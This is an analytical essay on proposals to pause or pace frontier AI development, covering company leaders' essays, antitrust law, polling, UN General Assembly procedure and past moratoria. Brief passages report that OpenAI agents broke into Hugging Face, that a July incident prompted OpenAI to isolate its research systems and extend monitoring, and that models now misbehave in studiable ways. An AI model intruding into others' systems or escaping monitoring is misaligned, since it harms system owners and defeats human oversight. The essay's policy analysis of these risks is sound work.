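Amodei wrote in his essay that he had not supported the 2023 letter because it was unclear what anyone would do with the extra time. Models then couldn't act coherently in the world or deceive people in any significant way, so he compared studying their alignment to doing human psychology experiments on bacteria. Today's models misbehave in ways that researchers can study. He thinks an extra year or two before AI reaches critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong, if developers spent it on alignment.

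The 2023 letter did propose using the six months to develop shared safety protocols that outside experts would audit, so the old objection was somewhat overstated. But Amodei is right that there is more to do now. OpenAI used its two weeks to isolate and attack its own research systems and to extend its monitoring, work that the July incident had shown to be necessary. It is much harder to know whether a longer delay would improve alignment as well as security. Amodei gives no test for when developers would have learned enough to speed up again.

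### Carlsmith's case for restraint

Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, argued more generally in 2026 that safety research takes time, even if AI does most of it. If developers reach each new generation of models before they know how to control it, humanity could lose control for good. He concluded that anyone who thinks this could realistically happen needs some way to slow down. He wants to "build the brakes" now and decide later whether to use them.

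He also questions the common belief that AI companies and countries are in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. His example has two countries and invented probabilities:

| | Country B holds back | Country B races |
|---|---|---|
| **Country A holds back** | 10% risk of extinction, and power is shared | 60% risk, otherwise B dominates |
| **Country A races** | 50% risk, otherwise A dominates | 50% or 60% risk, depending on who wins |

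Suppose country A values extinction at 0 and its own dominance at 1. If B races, A should race too, because racing is worth 0.5 and letting B win is worth at most 0.4. If B holds back, racing is still worth 0.5, but holding back is worth 0.9 times the value A places on a world of shared power. A should then hold back if that value is above about 0.56. Each country's best choice therefore depends on what it expects the other to do, as in a stag hunt.

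This is fairly good news for a coalition, since a public promise can change expectations even without enforcement. But both sides have to believe in the danger. Carlsmith acknowledges that a government that sees almost no risk of extinction would prefer to race whatever the other side does.

Carlsmith advocates restraint but lists many costs. He worries most that international restraint would concentrate power over AI in a few hands, and that it could give ground unwisely to authoritarian states. A badly designed pause could cause a political backlash without making anyone safer. It could also build up an "overhang", leading to a burst of training after the pause that society is unprepared for. Carlsmith thinks these costs could outweigh the benefits of the available options, even while serious danger remains. He also disagrees with campaigners who would give up technical safety work to concentrate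 on slowing AI down.

### What the November sequel added

On 30 November Amodei published a second essay, which set out five principles for American legislation. The most specific new idea is that a developer who finishes a model with much greater abilities would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to improve the next generation. A regulator could extend the wait. Under two of the other principles, the authorities could block a training run, as well as a release, if the model was too dangerous or its safeguards had fallen behind its abilities. They could therefore pause individual developers, although Amodei rejects a general pause.

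He also announced steps that Anthropic was taking on its own. According to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026), the company moved the start of pre-training for its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, to better protect the model's weights and improve its alignment. It will wait longer if those improvements are not good enough by January. Smaller research runs continue. Anthropic has moved dozens of technical staff to safety and related work and is moving more than 100 others. It will also try out its own 14-day waiting period.

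These steps are modest by Amodei's own standards. Fourteen days is less than a quarter of the shortest wait he wants the law to require, and six weeks is about a ninth of the first "extra year" he hopes for. Frontier training compute has recently grown fivefold a year, a rate at which it increases by about a fifth in six weeks.

Terry's *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (2026) reports that the essay was poorly received outside Anthropic. Representative Greg Casar replied that Congress should ban AI too powerful for humans to control, and said that he and Senator Bernie Sanders had a bill to do so (Common Dreams, *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*, 2026). The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz supports most of the principles but doubts that they would constrain companies, because a company acting in bad faith could game a risk report. He also wants Amodei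 to say whether a pause would be desirable if every relevant party joined it. The answer would matter to anyone building a coalition, since Amodei's chief stated objection to a pause is that authoritarian states might develop powerful AI first.

### Marketing and self-protection

Some critics think the companies are advertising. Shortly before Amodei's first essay, Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, said that AI labs were stressing security problems because they planned to sell cybersecurity products. David Sacks, a technology investor, asked why companies that wanted to slow down didn't simply do so.

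Others suspect the leading companies of trying to keep competitors out. Aidan Gomez, head of the smaller Canadian developer Cohere, called their plan "a cartel by any other name". Karpf (2026) points out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares when Amodei called for everyone to slow down.

The advertising charge has looked weaker since August. OpenAI stopped some training and estimates that its new monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing needed for the work being monitored. Anthropic has delayed its next model, and InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) reports Amodei's assurance that no security incident forced the delay. A company that wanted only publicity could have got it with smaller sacrifices. Still, Amodei's November essay also suited Anthropic's business interests. It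 described how Claude had sped up the company's work on replacing outside software, and shares in Salesforce, Adobe and Workday fell that day.

The charge of self-protection is harder to dismiss, because a slowdown that applies to everyone preserves the leader's position. Amodei wrote that coordinated pacing would give developers time "without sacrificing commercial advantage". His requests to block chip exports to China and to stop rivals from copying models through their outputs would also help Anthropic commercially.

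However, he wants the rules to cover only developers at or near the frontier, which would exempt most newcomers. He would also let states pass stricter laws and keep companies liable for harm even when they had followed the rules. An incumbent writing a law only for its own benefit would probably leave out these provisions.

The companies can take back everything they have offered, which matters more to a coalition than either charge. Anthropic once promised to pause training if its models' abilities outgrew its means of controlling them. It withdrew that promise in February 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), four months before it called for the world to have the option of a pause. In June it argued that a pause by one developer would mostly change who was in front. No frontier company has bound itself to stop a future training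 run on terms that an outsider could enforce.

### Why companies cannot simply agree to pause

American competition law might forbid AI companies from agreeing to pause together, even if they all wanted to. Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Courts judge most agreements between competitors under the "rule of reason", weighing their benefits and harms. But they usually condemn agreements to limit output without hearing any justification, and a joint pause is, in form, an agreement to stop developing products.

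Felstead explains that the legal risk grows with the strength of the commitment. A company that decides on its own to pause, even under public pressure, faces little risk because it has made no agreement with a competitor. It is riskier, but defensible, for companies to contract separately with the same auditor, who tests models and triggers pauses. A formal agreement between companies is the riskiest. The features that would make a pause work, such as notification, verification and penalties for cheating, would also prove that an agreement exists.

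Arguing that the pause was for safety might not help in an antitrust case. The Supreme Court once rejected an engineering society's defence that its ban on competitive bidding protected the public from dangerous work. Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient about catastrophic risks from AI, but a company's lawyers would still have to consider the risk of years of litigation and triple damages.

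In the first lawsuit, filed in California on 18 September, four consumers accused Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google of agreeing to slow the improvement of their products. Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, describes a complaint based on public statements and press reports, with no leaked documents. Amodei had written that some safety conversations would need a narrow waiver from the government. Altman replied that OpenAI would not wait for one, and an OpenAI executive then confirmed that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google for weeks. The plaintiffs treat Amodei's statement as proof that the companies knew the legal risk, and the two OpenAI statements as proof that they went ahead anyway.

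The US government has been unsympathetic to requests for an antitrust exemption. Federal Trade Commission chair Andrew Ferguson, giving his personal opinion, said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that want both new regulations and an antitrust exemption, according to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. The administration later called the companies' request "moat-digging", according to the headline of Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*.

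Some lawyers think the companies don't need an antitrust waiver for much of what they want to do. Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, sees several existing routes for collective safety work, and the authorities have previously said that competitors may share information about cybersecurity. The legal danger lies in agreeing to stop training, which goes much further than sharing test results.

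Felstead's cleanest solution is a law that requires developers to stop at given thresholds, because obeying a legal duty is not a conspiracy. A UN resolution would not create such a duty, so companies that negotiated with one another about how to follow it would probably face as much legal risk as they do now. A company that decided on its own to comply would face much less. States therefore have a reason to make the resolution precise enough that companies don't need to negotiate.

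### What the polls show

Most Americans want AI to develop more slowly. In an AP-NORC poll of 2,140 adults on 24–28 September 2026, 64% thought AI in the United States was developing too fast and 8% too slowly. Those who thought it was too fast included 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans (Labow, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, 2026). A CBS News/YouGov survey of 2,051 adults a week earlier found that people wanted to slow AI down but very few wanted to stop it completely (CBS News, *Will AI harm humans?*, 2026).

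Several polls have attached a cost to the question:

- A Fox News survey of registered voters in December 2025 offered a choice between careful development to manage risks and rapid development to stay ahead of countries like China. Balara (2025) reports that eight in 10 chose care.
- In an Axios Harris poll in May 2025, only 23% wanted companies to develop AI quickly to speed up breakthroughs, even at the price of mistakes (Axios' *Americans to business* (2025)).
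- In April 2026, a majority of voters preferred stricter rules even if the United States might lose its lead in AI, according to Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (2026).

Polls also found support for staying ahead of other countries in AI. Gallup found that Americans preferred to keep safety rules even if development slowed, but also that 79% thought it important for the United States to have more advanced AI than other countries. Most respondents in the CBS poll thought the United States had to develop AI faster than China. In the AP-NORC poll, by contrast, slightly fewer than half called competing with China a very important aim for AI policy, while about eight in 10 said the same of keeping AI under human control (Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026)).

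Many people evidently want both a slower pace and an American lead. A pause that China also joined could give them both. These polls therefore suggest more support for a joint pause than for a unilateral one, though none of the questions offered that choice. The downsides in the questions are also remote, such as a lost lead or a later breakthrough. Respondents did not have to weigh a pause against their pensions, even though Axios estimates that roughly 40% of the stock market is tied to hopes for AI. All of these polls are American, so a coalition builder can't use them to judge what voters elsewhere would accept.

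## Taking a pause to the UN General Assembly

A government that wants to turn this pressure into an international request can take it to the UN General Assembly, where no state has a veto. Getting a text on AI through the Assembly isn't very hard, and states have done it several times since 2024. But they haven't used any of those texts to ask developers to train smaller models or slow down, and the United States, which sponsored the first one, now rejects global governance of AI.

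### From draft to vote

A sponsor, usually one country's diplomatic mission in New York, starts the process by writing a draft resolution. The preamble recalls earlier texts and gives reasons, and the numbered operative paragraphs set out what the Assembly wants. Each operative paragraph opens with a verb, and diplomats argue over the verbs because they set the strength of the request. "Encourages" is mild and "calls upon" is firmer, while "decides" is for things the Assembly can do by itself, such as creating a committee. The central paragraph of a pause resolution might read, "Calls upon Member States to ensure that for six months no developer on their territory begins a training run above 10^26 FLOP."

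The sponsor then chooses whether to take the draft through a committee or directly to the full Assembly (the plenary). Much of the detailed drafting takes place between October and December in six Main Committees, on which every member sits, according to Global Issues' *The Takeaway Day 6* (2026). The First Committee handles disarmament and international security, the Second economic questions and the Third human rights. When a committee approves a draft, the plenary has to decide on it again. A sponsor that skips the committees can negotiate in plenary at any time of year, as the United States did in March 2024. In ARTICLE 19's *UN: AI resolution must prioritise human rights*, a group of civil society organisations criticised this "solo approach" and asked future sponsors to use the committees. Skipping them could matter a good deal for a pause, because frontier training compute, at its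 recent rate, grows by about half in the three months of a committee season.

Whichever route the sponsor takes, it holds informal meetings where any delegation can ask for changes, paragraph by paragraph. Sponsors often finish by circulating a final version under a "silence procedure", in which the text stands unless somebody objects by a set hour. Meanwhile, other states sign on as co-sponsors, an easy step that shows undecided delegations how much support the draft has.

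When the text comes up for decision, the presiding officer asks whether members can adopt it without a vote. If nobody objects, it passes by consensus, even if some members dislike it. A single delegation can force a vote by asking for one. Members can also propose amendments, which the meeting decides on before the draft. They can ask for a separate vote on one paragraph, so that a state can oppose that paragraph and still support the rest.

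Delegations then explain their votes, and a coalition builder should read these explanations closely. EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026) reports that Zambia abstained on an AI draft in November because poorer countries had no secure funding to take part in the UN's next AI meeting. A sponsor can do much more about an objection like that than about a state's opposition to the whole idea.

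A draft resolution that would cost the UN money needs a cost estimate from the Secretary-General and approval from the Assembly's budget committee. A bare request to pause would cost almost nothing, but an office that received notice of large training runs would need staff, and the United States has sharply cut its funding of the UN (Cyprus Mail, *UN chief calls for AI curbs and end to wars*, 2026).

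### Majorities and legal force

Article 18 of the UN Charter requires the votes of two-thirds of the members present and voting on "important questions" and more than half on all others. The Assembly's rules count only votes for and against as voting, so abstaining has the same effect on the result as being absent.

Suppose 90 members vote for a pause, 40 vote against, 50 abstain and 13 are absent. The resolution gets 90 of the 130 votes cast, or 69%, and clears the two-thirds threshold with three votes to spare, although only 47% of the 193 members supported it. Because a sponsor needs two supporters for every opponent under this rule, persuading one opponent to abstain helps as much as finding two new supporters.

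The majority a resolution needs depends partly on how its sponsor argues for it. The UN Charter requires a two-thirds majority for important questions, which include recommendations on maintaining international peace and security. A sponsor that presents uncontrolled AI as a threat to peace therefore gives opponents grounds to insist on two-thirds. A resolution about AI and development would probably need only a simple majority, but the security argument is the more natural one for a pause.

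A General Assembly resolution addressed to states is a recommendation under Articles 10 and 11 of the Charter, however large the majority. The Assembly's power is mainly over the UN itself, where it decides the budget and can create bodies and instruct them. It can't stop a company from training a model, but it could tell a panel of UN experts to propose a compute threshold and revise it as methods improve, even if the United States voted no.

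Resolutions can also have indirect legal effects. In its 1996 advisory opinion on nuclear weapons, the International Court of Justice, the UN's main court, wrote that Assembly resolutions, "even if they are not binding, may sometimes have normative value". They can help show that a rule of customary international law exists or is emerging. Such a rule arises when states generally follow a practice and believe the law requires it, a belief lawyers call *opinio juris*. The Court judges whether a resolution is good evidence of this belief by its content and the conditions of its adoption. A series of resolutions may also show the belief developing over time.

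The case was discouraging for anyone hoping to make law against the wishes of powerful states. Since 1961, the Assembly had passed repeated resolutions declaring the use of nuclear weapons unlawful. The Court held that these showed deep concern but did not establish a legal ban, noting that several had passed with substantial numbers of votes against and abstentions. A pause adopted by 90 votes to 40 would have the same defect. It would also be weak evidence of a legal rule, because a request to stop for six months is not a statement of what the law already requires. A training standard might eventually provide stronger evidence if the Assembly repeated it every year and states wrote it into their own laws.

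### The resolutions so far

| Date | Subject | Result | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2024 | Safe, secure and trustworthy AI for development | No vote | Lead sponsor |
| July 2024 | Helping developing countries to build AI capacity | No vote | Supported China's text |
| August 2025 | Creating the Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue | No vote | Let it pass |
| February 2026 | Approving the Panel's 40 members | 117–2, with 2 abstentions | Against |
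| November 2026 (committee only) | Supporting the Panel and the Dialogue | 79–57, with 47 abstentions | Against |

The first text had more than 120 co-sponsors. *The UN General Assembly Adopts U.S.-Led Resolution* (2024), a note by international lawyers, observes that the resolution sets goals and principles but creates no rules and starts no work on a treaty. The resolution covers only non-military AI. Its closest approach to a restriction is a paragraph asking states and others to refrain from using, or stop using, AI systems that cannot run without breaking human rights law or that "pose undue risks" to people's rights. The joint ARTICLE 19 statement strongly praised this wording and said that such language had been hard to secure.

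The paragraph is of limited help for a pause because it covers only the use of AI systems, so a developer could comply fully and still train any model. Each state also decides for itself which systems are bad enough to stop. Still, a drafter could build on the resolution, because every member allowed the adoption of a text under which some AI systems should not operate at all, and the text also encourages measures to reduce risks before deployment. Asking states to refrain from training certain systems would be a further step in the same direction, though a very large one.

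The General Assembly adopted China's resolution on 1 July 2024, with over 140 sponsors, according to ABC News' *UN adopts Chinese resolution with US support on closing the gap*. It urges rich countries to share knowledge and technology with poorer ones, and calls for a "fair, open, inclusive and non-discriminatory business environment" for AI. China's UN ambassador, Fu Cong, called the American and Chinese resolutions complementary and thanked the US for its help, but in the same remarks he attacked a proposed American rule restricting investment in Chinese AI and chips. The resolution is a good guide to what China and many developing countries want from the UN on AI, which is mostly more access to the technology. A draft that limited computing and offered them nothing in return would conflict with a resolution many of them sponsored.

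In August 2025 the Assembly passed a resolution creating two bodies. Members endorsed it unanimously, according to Briefly's *U.S. breaks with UN on global AI oversight*. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI assesses the evidence, and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a yearly meeting of governments and others. Neither body can tell a state or a company what to do.

The Panel has nonetheless given the slowdown debate an official source of evidence. Its preliminary report, in July 2026, listed difficulties in controlling AI among the technology's risks, according to Business Standard's *UN chief urges AI rivals to cooperate, warns against 'race on safety'*. In September the Panel published a brief on the OpenAI agents that had broken into Hugging Face. Governments that don't trust accounts from the companies or the Americans can cite the Panel instead.

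The first Global Dialogue met in Geneva in July 2026. One of its chairs, Rein Tammsaar, counted more than 4,000 participants and representatives from 170 countries, according to Donmez (2026), though Stokel-Walker gives slightly lower figures. It was not a meeting of people who wanted to slow down. Tammsaar called the risks "very real" but warned governments not to "stop the innovation". Annalena Baerbock, then president of the Assembly, spoke mainly about protecting children. She told governments that they need not wait for all 193 members to agree on a common framework, and that countries acting together could shape the rules first.

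### How the United States changed sides

When the Assembly adopted the American text in 2024, the US ambassador, Linda Thomas-Greenfield, said that its members had "chosen to govern artificial intelligence rather than let it govern us". The Trump administration took office in January 2025. That September, a month after the Assembly created the Panel and the Dialogue, White House science adviser Michael Kratsios told the Security Council that the United States totally rejected efforts by international bodies to assert centralised control over AI, according to the Arms Control Association's *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI*.

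The General Assembly voted on the Panel's members in February 2026. Guterres had proposed 40 people, chosen from more than 2,600 candidates, to serve for three years. Two are American and two are Chinese. According to AP, only the United States and Paraguay voted no, while Tunisia and Ukraine abstained (Ukraine because it objected to a Russian member). America's allies in Europe and Asia voted yes, along with Russia and China. The American delegate, Lauren Lovelace, said that "AI governance is not a matter for the U.N. to dictate" and that the United States would not cede authority to bodies that authoritarian regimes might influence.

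Kratsios (2026) stated this position that same month in *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*: "We totally reject global governance of AI." He argued that AI governance has to be local because it should serve the needs of particular people.

The administration also doubts that the danger is real. CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals* notes that Kratsios has called existential risk an "ideological fixation" and that the White House's AI Action Plan makes countering Chinese influence in international bodies a key policy. These are objections to the UN itself and to acting at all, so a better-drafted resolution would not remove them.

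The US might not oppose a draft limited to incident reporting, one of the four requests a training standard could make, but the draft would have to give the UN little role. In June 2026 Jacob Helberg, a senior State Department official, said that the White House was "highly skeptical of supranational bodies in the business of governance" but saw possible benefits in coordinating on certain national security threats (Nextgov's *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating on ‘real-world harms’* (2026)). Just before the September debate, the US Treasury secretary said that Washington had proposed that it and Beijing notify each other of AI incidents that affect national security.

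### The debates of September 2026

Speakers mentioned AI in 128 of the 194 speeches in the Assembly's general debate, the annual week in which leaders address the other members, compared with five speeches four years earlier. The Assembly's president, Khalilur Rahman, said that more delegations raised AI than raised climate change or human rights.

That is a count of mentions, and the speakers wanted very different things. Xinhua's *Roundup* (2026) summarises several of the speeches:

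- President Macron wanted independent audits of AI models, but he also wanted every region to have its own computing power, and said France meant to take part in the race to build frontier models.
- Brazil's President Lula attacked "a race with no ethical boundaries" and the power of a few technology companies.
- South Korea's President Lee worried that AI would deepen inequality.
- President Trump said of AI, "We're going to encourage it, not rein it in."

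Only Lula's complaint is close to the campaigners' case, and even he asked for regulation, not a halt. A sponsor couldn't assume any of the four would vote for a pause.

António Guterres came closest to requesting slower development. In his last address to the Assembly as Secretary-General, on 22 September, he asked leaders to "advance the conditions for the responsible pacing of AI" and to work towards a multilateral framework for managing AI risk, with independent oversight. He stopped short of asking for pacing itself. According to ITWeb's *UN chief warns about ‘killer robots’ amid AI debate*, he compared the task to how rival powers managed nuclear weapons in the Cold War, when they set up mechanisms to reduce misunderstandings.

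A week earlier, Guterres had said that pauses which are isolated, impossible to verify and unevenly applied would not solve the problem. He added that slowing AI down when the risks grow too great would take "more than good intentions", according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for global effort to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). His criticism applies fully to one company stopping alone and less to an Assembly text, which would address every state at once but would still need some means of verification to meet his standard. He also said that an international summit on AI would make sense "at the right moment". He leaves office on 31 December, so his successor will have to decide whether to pursue a summit or an Assembly text.

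On 23 September the debate moved to the Security Council, where France, a permanent member, held the presidency and its foreign minister chaired the meeting. It was the Council's first meeting specifically on safety risks from increasingly capable AI, including loss of human control, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). France justified the meeting by arguing that AI makes dangerous cyber, biological and chemical expertise easier to obtain. *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对* (尚 and 谭, 2026) reports the French minister's view that AI capabilities should develop no faster than people's ability to understand, assess and control the risks, which is a fair statement of pacing.

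Four outsiders briefed the meeting: Yoshua Bengio, who co-chairs the UN's Scientific Panel, Sam Altman, Dario Amodei and Clément Delangue of Hugging Face. Most of their requests, reported in Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026), could go into a training standard. Bengio wanted a common definition of AI incidents and a shared system for reporting them. Altman called for fast incident reporting and common standards for measuring the capabilities and risks of frontier models. Amodei suggested starting with narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons, and building systems that let states evaluate frontier models. Bengio went furthest by calling for licensing of frontier AI, according to Stanciuc's *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk* (2026). Depending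 on its terms, a licensing system could let governments refuse permission for a training run.

The United States and China responded differently. Kratsios said that rapid progress was "not a reason to pause its further development", according to dpa-AFX's *China Rejects 'quest For Digital Hegemony'; US Dismisses Global AI Governance*. He wanted the Council and similar bodies to share good practice that countries could use at home. Fu Cong called for closer cooperation on rules and emergency response, but he spent much of his speech on access. He accused "certain major Powers" of using monopoly to keep their technological edge, and said that AI "should not become rich countries' and rich people's game". China evidently welcomes a UN role in AI, but it didn't offer to slow down, and a pause that froze the present gap between American and Chinese models would be hard to reconcile with Fu's speech.

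### The November draft

No state appears to have tabled a draft asking for a pause or a training standard since those debates. Russia submitted the autumn's main AI text, co-sponsored by Belarus, Burkina Faso, North Korea and Nicaragua. The 13-paragraph text supports the work of the Panel and the Dialogue, according to 72news.ru's *Комитет ГА ООН одобрил российскую резолюцию об искусственном интеллекте* (2026). *Russia Challenges Western Grip on AI with UN Initiative* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, adds that the text opposes the monopolisation of AI by a few countries and companies, calls for wider access for developing nations and does not cover military uses.

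The Second Committee approved it on 24 November by 79 votes to 57, with 47 abstentions (42 in the Russian reports). China, India and Brazil voted for it. The plenary is due to decide in December.

The draft's reported contents would not slow any training run, but it met far more resistance than the Panel's members had in February. The United States said the draft favoured particular technologies and approaches. Ireland, speaking for the EU, objected that the draft departed from an earlier commitment and was an attempt to influence a separate UN process before the real discussions there had begun. Canada, speaking also for Australia and New Zealand, called its own objections mainly procedural. Japan, Norway, Switzerland and Paraguay also voted against. Mexico, which voted in favour, asked members to respect the mandates the Assembly had already given the two bodies.

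The vote shows how much the sponsor and the process matter for anyone planning a pause. European states had voted for the Panel over American objections nine months earlier, so they don't simply follow Washington. But they voted against a mild text that Russia brought and that, in their view, pre-empted other talks. A pause with the same lead sponsor would probably start with most of those 57 votes against it. The draft got 58% of the votes cast, enough for a simple majority. If a pause faced 57 opponents and counted as an important question, it would need 114 votes in favour, 35 more than the Russian draft received.

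### Consensus or a vote

Adopting a pause by consensus has the great advantage of including the frontier states. If the United States and China both let a text through, campaigners and other governments can quote it back to them. But seeking consensus also weakens the text, since any delegation can threaten to call a vote unless the sponsor softens a paragraph. In March 2024, consensus meant leaving out rules altogether, even though the American government of the day wanted the resolution.

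The United States let the resolution founding the UN's scientific panel on AI pass in August 2025, but the following February it forced a vote on the panel's 40 members and voted against appointing them. The same administration would surely force a vote on a pause, and might force one on a training standard that gave the UN any authority. A sponsor who insisted on consensus would now have to concede more than before, and could lose every paragraph that mattered. The February vote also shows that consensus binds states less than a sponsor might hope.

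A vote keeps the text intact and puts every state's position on record. It can also set up working institutions. The Panel publishes reports even though the United States, the most important AI power, voted against appointing its members. A majority could likewise ask the Panel to recommend a compute threshold or a common format for incident reports. But a majority cannot make developers cooperate, and UN experts would need at least as much access to company data and staff as METR had at Anthropic. Being heavily outvoted doesn't seem to shame the US government either. Its language about the UN was no softer in September than it had been in February, when almost all its allies voted the other way.

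A sponsor can partly combine consensus and voting. It could seek consensus on one resolution covering incident reporting and common tests, and put the pause to a vote in another. Or it could keep everything in one text and let opponents request a separate vote on the pause paragraph, so that a government could reject that paragraph and still support the rest. A single text is riskier, because the paragraph drops out if it loses the separate vote, and some opponents would reject the whole text for containing it.

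For now, putting a pause to a vote looks better than seeking consensus, if the sponsors come from several blocs and expect the United States to vote no. Consensus makes more sense for a narrow standard on incidents, the only subject on which the American position leaves some room for agreement. Neither resolution would affect the largest training runs unless the United States changed its position.

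Tony Oweke helped secure the creation of the Panel and the Dialogue as digital adviser to Kenya's UN mission, and is now a research fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank. He told Stokel-Walker that the companies' calls for a slowdown create political momentum but that, at the UN, this "isn't likely to change anything materially, at least in the short run". The UN has already settled on its institutions for AI, and Oweke sees the review in 2027 or 2028 as the chance to give them "more teeth", so that they could start work on norms and principles. Until then, states can still bring resolutions, as the United States and China each did in 2024.

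Oweke also criticised the technology companies for urging governments to cooperate while not taking a meaningful part in UN discussions of AI. That may be changing, since Altman and Amodei briefed the Security Council two days after his remarks appeared. He thinks any UN role beyond hosting frank discussions depends on persuading the US government, and then its allies, to trust the organisation, which he called "an extremely uphill task".

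## What earlier moratoria achieved

The General Assembly has called for pauses on other activities, including seabed mining, driftnet fishing, human cloning, the death penalty and anti-satellite missile tests. Some of these pauses held for years, although nobody had a legal duty to comply. Outside the Assembly, three governments stopped nuclear tests in 1958, and biologists asked one another in 1974 to postpone some genetic engineering. The table lists votes as for–against–abstaining.

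| Moratorium | Request | Support | Main objectors | What happened | Best explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear tests, 1958–61 | No tests during treaty talks | Separate promises by the US, the Soviet Union and Britain | France, which made no promise | Held for almost three years, until the Soviet Union resumed | Tests were too valuable to give up for long |
| Seabed mining, 1969 | No mining beyond national waters until an international regime exists | 62–28–28 | The US, the Soviet Union and other industrial states | No commercial mining for 50 years | Mining did not pay |
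| Recombinant DNA, 1974–75 | Defer two kinds of experiment | 11 signatories | A few leading biologists | No known breach before safety rules replaced it | Short, and funders supported it |
| Large driftnets, 1989 and 1991 | Stop using them on the high seas by the end of 1992 | No vote either time | Japan, South Korea and Taiwan | The main fleets stopped, with some later breaches | The US threatened trade sanctions |
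| Human cloning, 2005 | Prohibit all forms that violate human dignity | 84–34–37 | Britain, China, India, Japan and others | Cloning for research continued | The text went beyond what states agreed on |
| Death penalty, since 2007 | Suspend executions | 104–54–29 in 2007, 130–32–22 in 2024 | The US, China, India, Japan, Iran and others | More countries abolished it, but a few execute more people | States mostly join after changing at home |
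| Anti-satellite missile tests, 2022 | Promise not to destroy satellites in tests | 155–9–9 | China and Russia; India abstained | No known breach | Tests are easy to give up and hard to hide |

These seven cases can't yield a success rate for non-binding moratoria. They are well known and were chosen because their outcomes differ, while the Assembly has made many other requests that hardly anyone remembers. Successes are also hard to identify. Mining companies, for example, left the seabed alone for half a century, but they probably would have done so without a resolution.

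The cases are more useful for testing explanations of why a pause holds. It might hold because the activity was worth little to those who gave it up, because others could easily see a breach, or because a powerful state threatened to punish violators.

### Pauses that cost little

In 1969 nobody could yet mine the deep ocean floor commercially, though several companies hoped to. The UN General Assembly (1969) declared that, until an international regime existed, states and persons "are bound to refrain" from exploiting the seabed beyond national jurisdiction. The wording sounded like law, but the Assembly had no power to make law for its members. *Question of the reservation exclusively for peaceful purposes of the sea-bed* (1969), the UN's record, lists 62 votes in favour, 28 against and 28 abstentions. The United States, the Soviet Union and many other industrial states voted against, so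 the declaration had little support from the countries most likely to mine.

Companies did not treat the resolution as settling the matter. Deepsea Ventures claimed exclusive mining rights in an area of the Pacific about 1,300 kilometres off Mexico. Biggs, in *Deepsea's Adventures*, thought the claim had turned an abstract legal question into a real international problem. By the mid-1970s the industry had spent about $100 million on the technology. In 1980 Congress passed a law that let American companies obtain licences. In the law's findings, now in the U.S. Code (2023), Congress said that the United States had voted in 1970 to call seabed minerals the common heritage of mankind, but had expected a treaty to define what that meant.

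No commercial deep-seabed mining followed, mostly because it was unprofitable. Lockheed Martin still held licences almost 40 years after obtaining them but had decided that using them was not economically feasible, according to a critic of the Law of the Sea treaty in UNCLOS Debate's *U.S. can mine the deep seabed without ratifying UNCLOS*.

American interest in seabed minerals has since revived. The Congressional Research Service (2025) describes an April 2025 executive order that promotes their development, and bills in Congress that would block American permits or seek a new moratorium. In the *USA statement for ISA Assembly July 2025* (2025), the US delegation told the International Seabed Authority, which administers mining under the treaty, that the Authority's rules do not bind the United States. A pause that holds because an activity is unprofitable offers little protection once the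 activity becomes profitable. Frontier AI developers already spend billions of dollars on computing, so a pause on training would lack even this temporary advantage.

Giving up destructive anti-satellite tests also required little sacrifice, at least from the country that proposed it. In these tests, a state fires a missile from the ground at one of its own satellites, scattering debris that can endanger other spacecraft for decades. Russia's test in November 2021 created more than 1,500 trackable pieces. In April 2022 the United States promised to conduct no more such tests, and that December the UN General Assembly called on all states to make the same commitment in *Destructive direct-ascent anti-satellite missile testing* (2022).

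The resolution against destructive anti-satellite missile tests passed by 155 votes to 9, with 9 abstentions. Of the four countries that had carried out such tests, only the United States voted in favour, according to SpacePolicyOnline's *Space Companies Join Movement to Stop Debris-Producing ASAT Tests*. Sooi (2023), in *Direct-Ascent Anti-Satellite Missile Tests*, found that opponents wanted a binding treaty first and disliked a text that covered only one kind of weapon. By October 2023, only 37 states had pledged not to conduct the tests, fewer than a quarter of the number that had voted for the resolution. Sooi attributes part of the gap to developing countries' lack of technical and legal expertise, which an AI coalition could help address.

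The Federation of American Scientists' *Debris-Creating Anti-Satellite Tests Score Low on Strategic and Military Benefits* explains why countries lose little by giving up these tests. The debris threatens the tester's own satellites, and a military can check the same skills through missile-defence tests and simulations. Nobody disputes who carried out a test, so the country responsible also risks political isolation. The American pledge still allows tests that fire at an empty point in space.

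No state is known to have carried out a destructive test since Russia's. SpaceNews reported none in the first years of the moratorium, and at CSIS's May 2026 event *What Are the Biggest Space Threats in 2026?*, analyst Clayton Swope said that military activity in space had changed only gradually over the past year. This is weaker evidence of the moratorium's effect than it seems, because such tests were always rare, with none between the American test of 2008 and India's in 2019.

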